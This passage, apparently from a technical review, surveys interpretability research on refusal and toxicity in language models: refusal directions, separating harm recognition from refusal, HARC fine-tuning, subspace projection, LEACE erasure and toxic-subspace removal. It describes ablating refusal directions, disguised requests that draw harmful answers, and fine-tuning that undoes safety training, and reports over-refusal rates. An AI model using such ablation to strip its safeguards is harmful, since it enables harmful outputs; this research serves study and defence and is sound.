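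The extra directions did much less when added. In Qwen3 8B, adding the first direction induced refusal. The second did so on some prompts but soon made the output incoherent, the third and fourth had little effect, and the fifth had none. Ablating the extra directions may remove what is left of a single direction that the first eigenvector captured imperfectly, or the extra directions may carry something that refusal needs but that cannot trigger it alone. Winninger does not know whether the asymmetry is real or comes from a mistake in the implementation.

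The comparison between methods is also rough. Winninger ran the cone search with the models' reasoning mode turned off, which may have put that method at a disadvantage. Winninger also describes measuring refusal as the study's main problem, and the two AI judges that scored the answers agreed on 84% of them.

### Different reasons for refusing

Models also decline requests that are not harmful, for instance when they lack an ability or information. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, computed a difference-in-means direction for each of 11 categories of request. These included several kinds of unsafe request, questions that treat the model as a human, incomplete questions, and harmless requests that models tend to refuse by mistake. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine between two categories' directions was typically 0.4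 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to perpendicular. The directions for unsafe requests were more similar to one another than to those for missing abilities or information.

Despite these differences, the directions had similar effects when added. The test set contained harmful and harmless prompts, and Gemma normally refused half of each. With any of the 11 directions added at the chosen strength, it refused at least 92% of each. Such high rates leave little room for differences, but the balance between wanted and unwanted refusals was also similar at lower strengths. The direction for incomplete questions was an exception in a Qwen model, where it barely changed refusal rates. The directions also produced different styles of refusal. The direction for questions that treat the model as human made it stress that it is not human, while the direction for incomplete questions produced short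 expressions of confusion.

Removing directions gave less uniform results. In Gemma, removing any single category's direction ended at most 14.1% of refusals in a pool of prompts from all categories, while removing a direction computed from a mixture of the 11 categories ended 81.1%. The corresponding figures were 39.1% and 69.5% in Llama, and 73.5% and 87.1% in Qwen.

A simple model explains much of this. Suppose each category's vector is the sum of a shared refusal vector s and a topic vector of the same length, and that s and the topic vectors are all perpendicular to one another. Any two category vectors then have a cosine of 0.5. Each has a cosine of 0.71 with s, so projecting out one category vector removes only half of the stream's component along s (0.71² = 0.5). Averaging the 11 category vectors shrinks the topic part and raises the cosine with s to 0.96, so projecting out the average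 removes 92%. Adding any one of the 11 still pushes the stream along s, and its topic part could account for the style.

Joad and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using sparse autoencoders. They found a small set of features that many categories share, and a larger set specific to a style or subject. For each category, they averaged the vectors of the ten features most associated with refusal. Adding these averages gave much the same trade-off as adding the original directions.

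Sampling error could also produce cosines of about 0.5. The researchers estimated each direction from 32 prompts of each kind. If the error in each estimate had the same length as the true difference, two estimates of the same direction from separate samples would have a cosine of about 0.5. But sampling error alone would not group the directions by reason for refusing or give each its own style.

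Counting the principal components needed to explain the variance in activations is less informative. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that activations on wrongly refused harmless requests need more components to reach 80% of their variance than activations on refused harmful ones, and suggests that a small set of directions may therefore miss part of over-refusal. However, more varied prompts would also need more components, even if the model refused all of them in the same way.

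### Different kinds of harm

In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) found nearly parallel directions for different kinds of harmful content, almost the opposite of Joad and colleagues' varied directions. They trained linear probes for 55 kinds of harm in Llama-3.1-8B, mainly on attention outputs, where the probes worked slightly better than on the residual stream. At all but one layer, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the total squared length of the 55 probe vectors. Removing this direction raised the share of safe responses from 89% to 91%, as did removing all 55. Steering the model away from it worked better, and at the best setting every response was safe.

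However, the dominant direction may represent a difference between datasets rather than harm. The 55 categories came from one dataset and the safe prompts from another, so all the probes would share a direction that distinguished the two datasets. One of the categories is tax planning, which is hardly harmful. On other datasets, average accuracy fell from 90% to 65%. New probes were still highly accurate after the researchers removed each original probe's direction, so the dominant direction did not contain everything the probes could use.

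Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, used closely matched pairs instead, such as a plan for growing cannabis and the same plan for tomatoes. They computed a difference-in-means vector for each of 11 categories and another for a mixture of all of them, which they call general harm. They then subtracted each category vector's component along general harm, leaving a category residual that is perpendicular to general harm at that layer.

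Adding a residual to harmless instructions could still make a model judge them harmful. The effect was large for hate and violence and for adult content, but weak for several other categories. Most residuals also increased the cosine between later activations and the general harm vector more than random perpendicular directions did. One would expect this if a model first represents kinds of harm partly separately and then combines them in later layers. It is also further evidence that two perpendicular directions can belong to the same mechanism.

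A larger increase in a model's judgements of harm did not always come with more refusals. In Qwen2.5-7B, the residual for hate and violence increased judgements of harm by 60.6 percentage points but made the model refuse only 1.0% of harmless instructions. The residual for illegal activity increased judgements of harm by 5.1 points and made the model refuse 7.1% of harmless instructions.

### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

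Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that a model represents whether a request is harmful separately from whether it will refuse. They read activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the chat template, just before the reply begins. When the model mistakenly answered a harmful request, they found that its activations were closer to those of other harmful requests at the end of the instruction, but closer to those of answered harmless requests at the end of the template. When the model mistakenly refused a harmless request, its activations were closer to those of other harmless requests at the end of the instruction and to those of refused harmful requests at the end of the template.

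A difference in mean activations gives a harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction and a refusal direction at the end of the template. Their cosine similarity was only about 0.1 in Llama 2. This alone does little to show that they represent different things, since Llorente-Saguer also found very different directions after changing how he read the activations. Refusal rates don't distinguish the two, because adding either direction to harmless requests makes a model refuse.

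Zhao and colleagues asked models whether an instruction could cause harm, with "Certainly" or "No" as the possible answers. For harmless instructions, models normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed this to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction generally did not. Their conference slides also show the test on a harmful instruction, for which the normal answer is "Certainly". Either subtracting the harmfulness direction or adding the refusal direction changed that answer to "No".

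The refusal direction may therefore only promote negative words. If so, a "No" for a harmless instruction does not show that the model's judgement was unaffected, because the direction pushes towards "No" whatever the model has concluded. A commenter on the LessWrong post *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* asked whether "No" should count as a refusal. The researchers replied that the direction may work shallowly, by eliciting refusal words. Asking whether the instruction is safe, so that "No" means harmful, would help test this explanation. The evidence for the harmfulness direction is stronger, because it changed answers both from "Yes" to "No" and from "No" to "Yes".

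A later test on 15 models supports the difference between the end of the instruction and the end of the template. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) used a score that compares an activation with the averages for harmful and harmless prompts. Prompts that look more harmful score higher, and any model is also more likely to refuse them, so the comparison included only harmful prompts that equal numbers of other models had refused. The score predicted a model's own refusals with an AUROC of 0.59 at the end of the instruction and 0.76 at the end of the template, where information about the model's own decision began to appear 40% to 50% of the way through the layers.

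However, the model's representation at the end of the instruction may reflect little understanding of harm. On reworded prompts, the score at that position had an AUROC of 0.65, while a classifier trained on the same examples using only word and phrase frequencies reached 0.75. Linear probes at that position did better, but only about as well as classifiers trained on general-purpose text embeddings.

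The two steps, recognising harm and producing refusal, also seem to change differently in training. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) compares 18 pairs of models to see what changes in post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In every pair, MLP layers contributed more to refusal specifically on harmful inputs. The final quarter of the network supplied a median of 23% of this contribution before post-training and 64% after. The paper suggests that improving safety may require strengthening the step that produces refusal as well as the one that recognises harm.

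### HARC

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) introduced *HARC* (Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling), a fine-tuning method that trains the harmfulness and refusal signals to appear together. In Llama-3.1-8B, the directions for these signals were closely aligned around layer 12 but nearly perpendicular at layer 27. The researchers also computed both directions from the first 32 tokens of responses. When a disguised request got a harmful answer, signs of harm could be weak in the prompt and then appear as the model wrote its answer.

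For a harmful prompt, HARC minimises

max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

where p_harm and p_ref are the activations' cosines with the two directions, each at its own token position, and m is a target value. For harmless prompts, it penalises positive cosines. It does the same with the response directions, and also trains the model to write refusals to harmful requests while keeping its output on harmless ones close to the original.

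The table compares HARC with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. Harmful answers are averaged over four kinds of disguised request, and wrong refusals are counted on XSTest's harmless questions. General ability is averaged over five benchmarks. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Training | Harmful answers | Wrong refusals | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | none | 43.0 | 10.9 | 66.8 |
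| Llama-3.1-8B | ordinary | 15.7 | 23.9 | 64.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HARC | 9.2 | 3.5 | 67.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | none | 63.2 | 9.1 | 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ordinary | 25.7 | 33.9 | 63.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HARC | 13.3 | 2.6 | 71.7 |

These are good results, particularly the fall in wrong refusals. HARC worked less well on requests disguised as code, where the Llama model's rate of harmful answers fell only from 35% to 29%. Such requests produced little activation along either direction, so the training had little to amplify. Chua and colleagues also found that further fine-tuning on harmful examples could undo the protection.

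The results do not show that recognising harm now causes the model to refuse. The loss adds two separate terms, so training can raise each cosine without linking recognition to refusal. One could test for a link by removing the harmfulness direction from the model before and after HARC and checking whether this reduces refusals more after training.

### Experiments that would separate the explanations

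Three experiments would help distinguish several mechanisms from one mechanism with many inputs, and both from errors in measuring a single direction.

| Experiment | One direction, measured with error | Many directions, one mechanism | Several mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute each category's direction twice, from separate prompts | The two estimates agree no better than those for different categories | They agree better | They agree better |
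| Add a direction early, but hold the shared refusal signal in later layers at its normal value | Refusals do not increase | Refusals do not increase | Refusals still increase |
| Remove each category's direction in turn | Refusals fall in all categories | Refusals fall in all categories, perhaps unequally | Refusals fall mainly in the matching category |

The second experiment is the most decisive because it tests whether different directions act through the same later signal. Park, Jeong and colleagues showed that category residuals strengthen a shared harm signal, but they did not hold that signal fixed to see whether the effect on refusal disappeared. Holding it fixed requires a good estimate of the signal, because any part left free to change could look like a second mechanism.

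Joad and colleagues provide half of the evidence needed for the third experiment. They report that removing a safety direction ended most refusals of unsafe requests but left refusal rates of roughly 30% to 50% for requests involving missing abilities or information. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that removing one such direction ended under 2% of refusals in Gemma's mixed pool. A shared vector with different topic parts could also leave some refusals in place. The case for separate mechanisms would be stronger if removing a direction for missing information also left refusals of unsafe requests intact.

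For harmful requests, current evidence favours many directions acting through one largely shared refusal mechanism over several separate mechanisms. It is less clear whether models use the same mechanism when they decline for lack of information.

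## What does projecting onto or out of a subspace isolate?

If several directions control a behaviour, we can group them into a subspace and keep or remove the subspace at once. What this isolates depends on how many directions the subspace includes, which other behaviours overlap with it, and which directions count as perpendicular.

### Projectors and rank

Let V be a matrix whose k columns are perpendicular unit vectors in a residual stream with d dimensions. The matrix P = VVᵀ projects orthogonally onto the subspace that these columns span, so Ph is the part of the activation h inside the subspace and (I − P)h is the rest. When k = 1, replacing h with (I − P)h is directional ablation. A randomly oriented vector has on average k/d of its squared length inside the subspace, which is about 0.24% for ten directions in a stream with 4,096 dimensions.

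Partial removal replaces h with h − βPh, which multiplies the part inside the subspace by 1 − β. Setting β = 0.5 halves that part, β = 1 deletes it, and β = 2 reverses it. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) describes this reversal as a standard way to swap a concept for its opposite.

The operation is reversible unless β is exactly 1, so a new linear probe can compensate with larger weights. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (Razdan and Balamurugan, 2026) tested a similar soft filter on seven character traits in three models. Newly trained probes had an average accuracy of 0.893 both before and after filtering. Deleting one well-chosen direction lowered accuracy to 0.663, while deleting a random one had no effect. Partial removal can still change the model's behaviour, because the later layers keep their old weights.

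To choose k, the number of directions in the subspace, researchers often stack the differences between paired activations as the rows of a matrix and compute its singular value decomposition. The square of each singular value, divided by the sum of all the squares, is the share of the differences' total squared length along that direction. If the singular values are 10, 6, 2, 1.9 and 1.8, a plot of them has an elbow after the second, which suggests k = 2. The first two directions hold 93% of the total, so a threshold of 75% also gives k = 2, but a threshold of 95% gives k = 3. A direction can be kept under either rule without having anything to do with the behaviour.

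### Removing two overlapping behaviours

Suppose two behaviours have the directions a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8). Projecting a out of b leaves (0, 0.8), which has 64% of b's squared length. Adding this remainder to an activation does not change the component along a.

The residual contains more than what is specific to b. In the earlier model of refusal categories, a = s + t and b = s + u, where s is the shared part, t is specific to a, u is specific to b, and all three are perpendicular and equally long. Removing a from b leaves s/2 + u − t/2, which keeps half of the shared part and has a negative component along t.

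Removing both behaviours from an activation one after the other also has a problem, because the second ablation can reintroduce a component along the first direction. Ablating a from x = (1, 1) gives (0, 1), and ablating b from that gives (−0.48, 0.36), which has a component along a. The opposite order gives (0, −0.12), which has a small component along b. Each further round of both ablations multiplies what remains by 0.36.

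Removing the joint span of a and b in a single step avoids this. The Gram–Schmidt procedure finds perpendicular unit vectors for the span by keeping a and scaling the part of b perpendicular to a to length one, which gives (0, 1). Here the span is the whole plane, so x becomes (0, 0) whichever vector comes first. But this method removes more. A third behaviour along (0, 1) would lose 64% of its squared length if we ablated b alone, but it loses all of it when we remove the span.

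### Which directions count as perpendicular

Two vectors are orthogonal when their inner product is zero, and the ordinary dot product is only one choice. Any symmetric matrix M with positive eigenvalues defines another, uᵀMv. With M = [[1, −0.75], [−0.75, 1]], aᵀMb = 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, so a and b are orthogonal although the ordinary angle between them is 53 degrees. Removing a direction r under this inner product means subtracting

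r (rᵀMh)/(rᵀMr)

from h. Removing a from (1, 1) now gives (0.75, 1), and removing b from that gives (0, 0). The opposite order gives the same result. In ordinary geometry, this is an oblique projection. It subtracts along r, but it measures how much to subtract along a different direction, Mr.

A common choice for M is the inverse of the activations' covariance matrix Σ. This is equivalent to whitening the activations and then taking the ordinary dot product. Whitening multiplies the activations by Σ^(−1/2), which makes their coordinates uncorrelated, each with variance 1. The M in the example is, up to scale, the inverse covariance of two coordinates with equal variance and a correlation of 0.75. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) explains that Park and colleagues' redefined dot product also amounts to whitening, but with the covariance of the unembedding vectors.

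Whitening makes representations look closer to orthogonal. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) compared the activations for 128 randomly chosen entities in several language models. Ordinary angles were systematically shifted away from 90 degrees, but angles under an inner product estimated from 100,000 Wikipedia activations centred close to 90. This is weak evidence that the second inner product is the right one, because the estimate is designed to remove shared structure from typical activations, and low cosines are then expected by chance. The covariance also describes the directions in which activations vary, which may differ from the directions that affect later layers.

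### Least-squares concept erasure

*LEACE* (2023) introduced least-squares concept erasure, which makes the smallest edit that hides a labelled concept from linear predictors. For a concept that is either present or absent, the formula reduces to

h′ = h − r (rᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ))/(rᵀΣ⁻¹r)

where r is the difference in means, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of all the activations. Since Σ⁻¹r points along the linear discriminant, LEACE measures the concept along the discriminant and subtracts it along the difference in means.

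The paper's example has two coordinates. The first is +1 or −1 at random, and the second is the first plus a label that is also +1 or −1. An orthogonal projection hides the label by setting the second coordinate to zero, which produces an average squared change of 2. LEACE computes the label by subtracting the first coordinate from the second, then removes only the label from the second coordinate. This leaves the second coordinate equal to the first and produces an average squared change of 1.

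After the edit, the average activation is the same with and without the concept. The paper proves that no linear predictor can beat a constant guess under any convex loss, such as the one used to train logistic probes, if and only if these averages are equal. Replacing a predictor's outputs with their average within each class cannot raise the expected value of a convex loss. If the classes have the same average activation, a linear predictor's average output is also the same for every class, so a constant guess does at least as well.

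Ablating the difference in means also makes the averages equal, so it gives the same guarantee as LEACE, but with a larger edit. Gaintseva and colleagues prove that the two methods coincide when activations have a mean of zero and are already white, but real activations meet neither condition. If all activations have a component of about 5 along r, ablation shifts each by about 5, while LEACE leaves their overall average unchanged.

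Ablating a probe's weight vector gives no such guarantee. In the earlier example, the difference in means was (1, 0) and the discriminant pointed along (1, −0.8). Ablating the discriminant leaves the class means 0.62 apart, so a new probe can still separate the classes. This may be why Shah and colleagues could train accurate new probes for harm after removing the directions of the old ones. Iterative nullspace projection tries to remove what is left by training a probe, ablating its weight vector and repeating. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), 32 rounds left the AUROC for detecting correct answers at 0.58 to 0.75 in five models. Removing a direction optimised to defeat all linear probes reduced the AUROC to chance.

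A larger edit can exaggerate how much a model depends on a concept. The *LEACE* paper erased parts of speech from the input to every layer, fitting the layers in order because each edit changes the activations that later layers receive. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE, but to 3.24 with an orthogonal projection that gives the same guarantee. Erasing random subspaces of the same size left the loss at 0.69. The model does use parts of speech, but much of the damage from the orthogonal projection was to other information. However, LEACE's oblique projection can lengthen vectors, and at some layers the activations grew without limit until the researchers mixed in some of the orthogonal projection.

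### What the guarantee leaves out

LEACE equalises only the averages of activations with and without the behaviour. If those with it lie equally often at +2 and −2 along some direction, and those without it equally often at +1 and −1, both averages are zero, but distance from zero still identifies the behaviour perfectly. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports that a nonlinear probe recovered a binary attribute from text embeddings with 88.0% accuracy before LEACE and 84.5% after it.

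Even a linear score can remain informative when both classes have the same average score, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out for AUROC. Suppose clean text always scores 0, while toxic text scores 1 in 90% of cases and −9 in the other 10%. Both averages are 0, so the guarantee holds, but the AUROC is 0.9, and a threshold of 0.5 would catch 90% of toxic text with no false alarms. Averages can also match overall but differ within each topic, if the differences cancel across topics.

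The guarantee also applies only to the distribution used to estimate the averages and covariance. In Razdan and Balamurugan's test, LEACE's one direction lowered accuracy to 0.663, where chance was 0.5. They fitted it on 120 examples, far fewer than the residual stream has coordinates, so its estimates of the averages and covariance were probably imprecise.

*MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) erases more than the differences between class averages. Its strongest version applies LEACE, removes two directions along which the classes' covariances differ most, and then repeatedly trains a nonlinear probe and moves each activation against the probe's gradient. To avoid damaging other information, it restricts each move to directions in which similar natural activations vary. In 119 settings across text and images, restricting the moves gave a better trade-off between erasing the target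 concept and preserving other concepts. But the edit differs for each activation, so the method does not identify a single subspace that contains the concept.

### Toxic subspaces from paired sentences

Singh and colleagues built their toxic subspace from gradients. Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO*, instead built one for each layer directly from pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences. They took 500 sentences from Wikipedia, each with a generated toxic counterpart, and computed the difference between the two activations for every pair. They projected μ, the average non-toxic activation, out of these differences and kept the top k singular vectors, which span the toxic subspace. They then multiplied the output matrix of each MLP in roughly the upper half of the network by I − P, where P is the projection onto that layer's subspace.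 This stops those MLPs from writing into the subspace, though other parts of the model still can.

In GPT-2 Medium, μ corresponded to punctuation and common words such as "the", and the top two singular vectors corresponded to swear words and insults. The third and fourth corresponded to general topics such as nations and disclaimers, so a larger k would have removed more than toxicity. An automatic method for choosing k usually suggested 2 or 3. Uppaal and colleagues searched around such values and used 2 for GPT-2 and 10 for four larger models.

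With k = 2, toxicity in GPT-2 fell from 48.0% to 26.8%, while perplexity rose from 29.7 to 32.5. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fine-tunes a model on preferred and rejected texts, lowered toxicity only to 36.4% with four times as many pairs. Without the step that protects μ, toxicity fell to 9.9%, but perplexity reached 94.9 and the model wrote nonsense, so a low toxicity score is of little use unless the text is still fluent.

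Swapping the toxic and non-toxic labels in half of the pairs made almost no difference, because a swap only reverses the sign of a row in the matrix of differences, which leaves its singular vectors unchanged. This makes the method robust to labelling errors, as Uppaal and colleagues point out, but it also means that the method finds whatever varies most between paired sentences, so it isolates toxicity only if the pairs differ mainly in toxicity.

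Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Projecting Out the Malice*, argue that extracting a subspace at each layer picks up noise wherever a layer has little to do with toxicity. In a small Qwen3 model, the top direction corresponded to swear words at layers 21 and 22, but to words such as "Conference" and "Broadcasting" at layer 27. Their method, GLOSS, builds one subspace for the whole model:

1. At each layer, find the top singular vectors of the differences between MLP outputs on 500 pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences.
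2. Multiply each vector by the unembedding, and score it by the share of its top tokens that appear on a list of bad words. Keep only vectors that score well above average.
3. Apply principal component analysis to the vectors from all layers, and keep enough components to explain 75% to 80% of their variance.

GLOSS then projects this subspace out of the MLP output matrices, mostly from the middle layers upwards. Duan and colleagues tested it on six models of 4 to 14 billion parameters. For four of them, the table gives results for the original model, Uppaal and colleagues' layer-wise method and GLOSS, in that order. Toxicity is a classifier's average score, from 0 to 1, on 1,199 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. Fluency measures the variety of word sequences, so it falls when a model repeats itself.

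| Model | Toxicity | Perplexity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.452 / 0.317 / 0.253 | 10.60 / 12.47 / 11.38 | 5.41 / 5.25 / 5.35 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.469 / 0.227 / 0.214 | 9.67 / 10.75 / 10.14 | 5.59 / 4.72 / 5.42 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.427 / 0.296 / 0.245 | 9.71 / 11.59 / 11.16 | 5.44 / 4.24 / 5.17 |
| Gemma2-9B | 0.424 / 0.231 / 0.228 | 15.76 / 18.76 / 17.37 | 5.40 / 4.22 / 4.94 |

In Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-14B, GLOSS reduced toxicity on these prompts barely more than the layer-wise method did, but it damaged the text less. The ranking step matters. Without it, toxicity in Qwen3-8B was 0.298 and perplexity was 15.24.

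As a control, Duan and colleagues also removed random subspaces of the same size. Toxicity stayed within about 0.01 of the original in all four models, so general disruption does not explain the reduction from removing the toxic subspace. But surprisingly, removing random subspaces raised perplexity even more than removing the toxic one.

The evidence that toxic directions recur across layers is mixed. The top directions of some neighbouring layers, such as 20 and 21 in the small Qwen3 model, had cosine similarities close to 1, but other layers' directions were much less similar. In another test, the researchers added 100 times a middle layer's toxic direction to average activations from the first and last layers, and the unembedding then gave swear words for both. This was almost bound to happen, because the unembedding is linear and a large enough multiple of a vector that corresponds to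 swear words will dominate any activation it is added to. The table provides better evidence, since one shared subspace works at least as well as a separate one for each layer.

The bad-word list also ties the subspace to explicit vocabulary, as the gradient of a toxic token's probability does. Duan and colleagues note that one could rank directions by another signal, such as a classifier's score.

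### Isolating one value from others

Subtracting the overlap between steering vectors works poorly when the vectors are nearly parallel. In *VIAS*, Mittal, Anand and colleagues (2026) wanted separate vectors for 21 workplace values, such as integrity, confidentiality and innovation, but their scenarios usually involve several values at once. When they contrasted responses that followed all of a scenario's values with responses that violated them all, the average cosine between vectors for different values was 0.91 to 0.94. They then applied Gram–Schmidt, which assigned the shared part to the values with the most examples and left the vectors for the other values with only 5% to 30% of their length.

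Value-isolating activation steering (VIAS) changes the examples instead. The model responds to the same scenario under two system prompts, one listing all the relevant values and the other listing all but the target value. A second model judges the responses, and VIAS keeps a pair only if the first response follows the target value, the second does not, and both follow at least half of the other values. Of about 2,965 candidate pairs per model, 384 to 803 passed.

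The mean absolute cosine fell to 0.09 in Qwen, 0.10 in Mistral and 0.45 in Phi. Some of this drop may be due to noise rather than isolation. Qwen had 384 pairs for 21 values, or about 18 per value, which is few enough that sampling error alone could lower the cosines.

The table shows the percentage of 800 test scenarios in which the response followed every relevant value. Plain steering uses the contrast between following and violating all the values. The values prompt gives the model a list of the relevant values.

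| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 60.8 | 63.9 | 61.6 |
| Plain steering | 60.4 | 65.8 | 61.6 |
| VIAS | 62.4 | 66.1 | 66.2 |
| Values prompt | 67.4 | 72.1 | 60.5 |
| Values prompt and plain steering | 67.0 | 72.5 | 57.8 |
| Values prompt and VIAS | 69.6 | 75.2 | 72.6 |

VIAS beat plain steering in every comparison, but by less than three points in Qwen and Mistral. In those two models, its gains over the prompt alone were not statistically significant. Mittal and colleagues saw the large gain in Phi when they steered at layer 16, but not at layer 27.

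These gains most likely come from a better general direction for compliance, computed from pairs that differ less in other ways. They do not come from controlling values separately, since the VIAS rows in the table use a single vector in every scenario, the average over all retained pairs for all 21 values. A version that combined only the vectors for a scenario's own values did worse than this average in all three models. Mittal and colleagues also steered towards one value at a time and divided the change in that value by the average size of the changes in the others. The ratio was 0.45 in Phi and negative in Qwen and Mistral, where compliance with the target value fell.

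## How do the model's branches determine what is isolated?

A projector isolates part of the residual stream at one layer. The next layer copies that part along the skip path and adds what attention and the MLP compute from it, so the same concept can lie along a different direction one layer later. Projecting a concept out before a layer therefore generally removes something different from projecting it out after that layer.

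### Moving directions through a layer

Write a layer as h → h + F(h), where F(h) is everything the computing branches add at one token position, and let J_F be the Jacobian of F. A small push δ at the input changes the output by about

(I + J_F)δ = δ + J_F δ

The skip path carries the first term, and the computing branches produce the second. If a concept occupies a subspace U before the layer, small movements within U become movements within (I + J_F)U after it. A behaviour direction y at the output travels the other way, through the transpose:

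(I + J_F)ᵀy = y + J_Fᵀy

Here too, the first term comes from the skip path and the second from the branches. Using one fixed vector at every layer amounts to keeping only the skip terms.

F itself contains two branches in sequence. If J_A and J_M are the Jacobians of attention and the MLP, the whole layer has the Jacobian

(I + J_M)(I + J_A) = I + J_A + J_M + J_M J_A

so a push can go through neither branch, through either one, or through attention and then the MLP. Every further branch doubles the number of paths. Everett (2026), in *Transforming Rank*, grouped the paths through a randomly initialised network of 48 feedforward blocks by how many blocks they pass through. Paths through only three blocks contributed most. Trained models with attention may differ, but it is a useful picture of a deep network as a sum of mostly short paths.

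Pushing a concept direction u forward and pulling y back give the same dot product, so they measure the same sensitivity of the behaviour score to the concept. But projections also depend on lengths and angles, which a layer usually changes.

### Projecting before or after the layer

Suppose coordinate 1 of a two-dimensional stream measures how angry a text is, and coordinate 2 determines the logit of an insulting next word. A layer adds coordinate 1 to coordinate 2, so J_F = [[0, 0], [1, 0]]. The concept direction before the layer is u = (1, 0), the behaviour direction after it is y = (0, 1), and the pushed-forward concept direction is (1, 1). The table shows what happens to the activation (2, 1).

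| Intervention | Activation after the layer | Insult logit |
|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 3) | 3 |
| Remove (1, 0) before the layer | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Remove (1, 0) after the layer | (0, 3) | 3 |
| Remove (1, 1) after the layer | (−0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |

Removing the anger vector before the layer prevents the copy. Removing it after the layer doesn't, because the copy is already in coordinate 2. Removing the pushed-forward direction removes the copy, but it also removes half of the insult logit that had nothing to do with anger and leaves a negative amount of anger. Only the first intervention gives the activation that the layer would have produced from a calm text.

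### Remainder and leakage

The same problem arises when we measure how much of a behaviour depends on a concept. Let P be the projector onto U, and P′ the projector onto the pushed-forward subspace (I + J_F)U. We can split the behaviour direction y after the layer, into an aligned part a = P′y and a remainder r = y − a, or we can pull y back first and split it at the input using P. Pulling back the first remainder does not in general give the second.

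The pulled-back r is always perpendicular to U. For any u in U, its dot product with (I + J_F)ᵀr equals the dot product of (I + J_F)u with r, which is zero because (I + J_F)u lies in the pushed-forward subspace. The pulled-back a has no such guarantee, and the part of it that falls outside U is the leakage:

b = (I − P)(I + J_F)ᵀa

The remainder at the input is therefore

r_in = (I + J_F)ᵀr + b

In the example, y pulls back to (1, 1), with (0, 1) coming from the skip path and (1, 0) from the branch. Removing the component along u leaves a remainder of (0, 1) at the input. At the output, y splits into an aligned part, (0.5, 0.5), and a remainder, (−0.5, 0.5). The output remainder pulls back to (0, 0.5). The aligned part pulls back to (1, 0.5), which consists of (1, 0) along anger and a leakage of (0, 0.5). This leakage and the pulled-back remainder add up to the input remainder of (0, 1),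 so half of the input remainder comes from the part of y that was aligned with anger at the output.

The chain rule extends this step to a stack of layers. The remainder at the first layer is the final remainder pulled back through every layer, plus each layer's leakage pulled back from the layer where it arose. This sum is exact, but only for the derivatives at one activation.

### When leakage vanishes

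The leakage also has a skip term and a branch term:

b = (I − P)a + (I − P)J_Fᵀa

In the example, J_Fᵀa is (0.5, 0), which lies along anger, so the branch term is zero and all the leakage comes through the skip path. The branch tilted the concept towards coordinate 2 on the way forward, and the skip path carries the tilted vector back unchanged.

Leakage vanishes for a particular behaviour if y is perpendicular to the pushed-forward concept, since a is then zero, or if the two terms happen to cancel. It vanishes for every behaviour only if anything perpendicular to the concept before the layer is still perpendicular to it afterwards. The skip path leaves every subspace where it was, so the simplest way to meet this condition is for attention and the MLP to write to U only in response to what is in U, and to the rest of the stream only in response to the rest. Otherwise, their departures from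 this rule must cancel exactly.

In general, U avoids leakage only if it is spanned by right singular vectors of I + J_F, which are perpendicular input directions that remain perpendicular at the output. For the example layer, these are roughly (0.85, 0.53) and (−0.53, 0.85). A concept along either direction would not leak, but anger leaks because it lies along neither. A layer that only rotated the stream, or stretched it equally in all directions, would cause no leakage for any concept. The same condition determines whether projecting U out before a linear layer gives the same activation as projecting (I + J_F)U out after it.

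One could also change the inner product so that two input vectors count as perpendicular when the layer maps them to perpendicular outputs. Removing u from (2, 1) then gives (−0.5, 1), which the layer maps to (−0.5, 0.5), as shown in the last row of the table. The two projections agree by construction. But J_F varies with the activation, so each prompt would need its own inner product. Agreement also does not make (−0.5, 0.5) a better answer than (0, 1).

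In *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, Chen, Liu and Cao (2026) divided remainders of this kind among the operations in a network. They found that the contributions from normalisation, residual wiring and final-layer mismatch are zero only under special conditions.

### Two routes through attention

The skip path connects a token position only to itself, so every path from an earlier token to a behaviour score computed at the last token passes through attention at least once. Projecting a concept out at the earlier position can therefore change the score only by changing what attention carries from there to later positions.

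An attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors computed from the tokens. Changing one token's activation can affect this output in two ways, which Emadi (2026) separates in *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability*. It changes the vector that the head copies from that token (the value pathway), and it can also change how the head distributes its weights (the attention-weight pathway). An analysis that freezes the attention pattern keeps only the value pathway.

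The attention-weight pathway can matter even when attention weights are so small or large that they hardly respond to their own scores. Emadi proves that the response to changing many scores at once depends on how evenly the attention can be divided between two groups of tokens. The measure of evenness is the largest value of 4p(1 − p) over all possible splits, where p and 1 − p are the groups' total weights. It is 0 if one token gets all the attention, 0.36 if one token gets 90%, and 1 if some split is exactly even. In three early training runs of models with 774 million parameters, the average largest weight rose from 0.010 to 0.174, but the median of this measure stayed close to 1 at every layer checked. Attention therefore became more selective but remained almost as sensitive as it could be in at least half of the sampled cases.

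### What normalisation removes

The usual way to normalise the vector that a branch reads is RMSNorm, which computes

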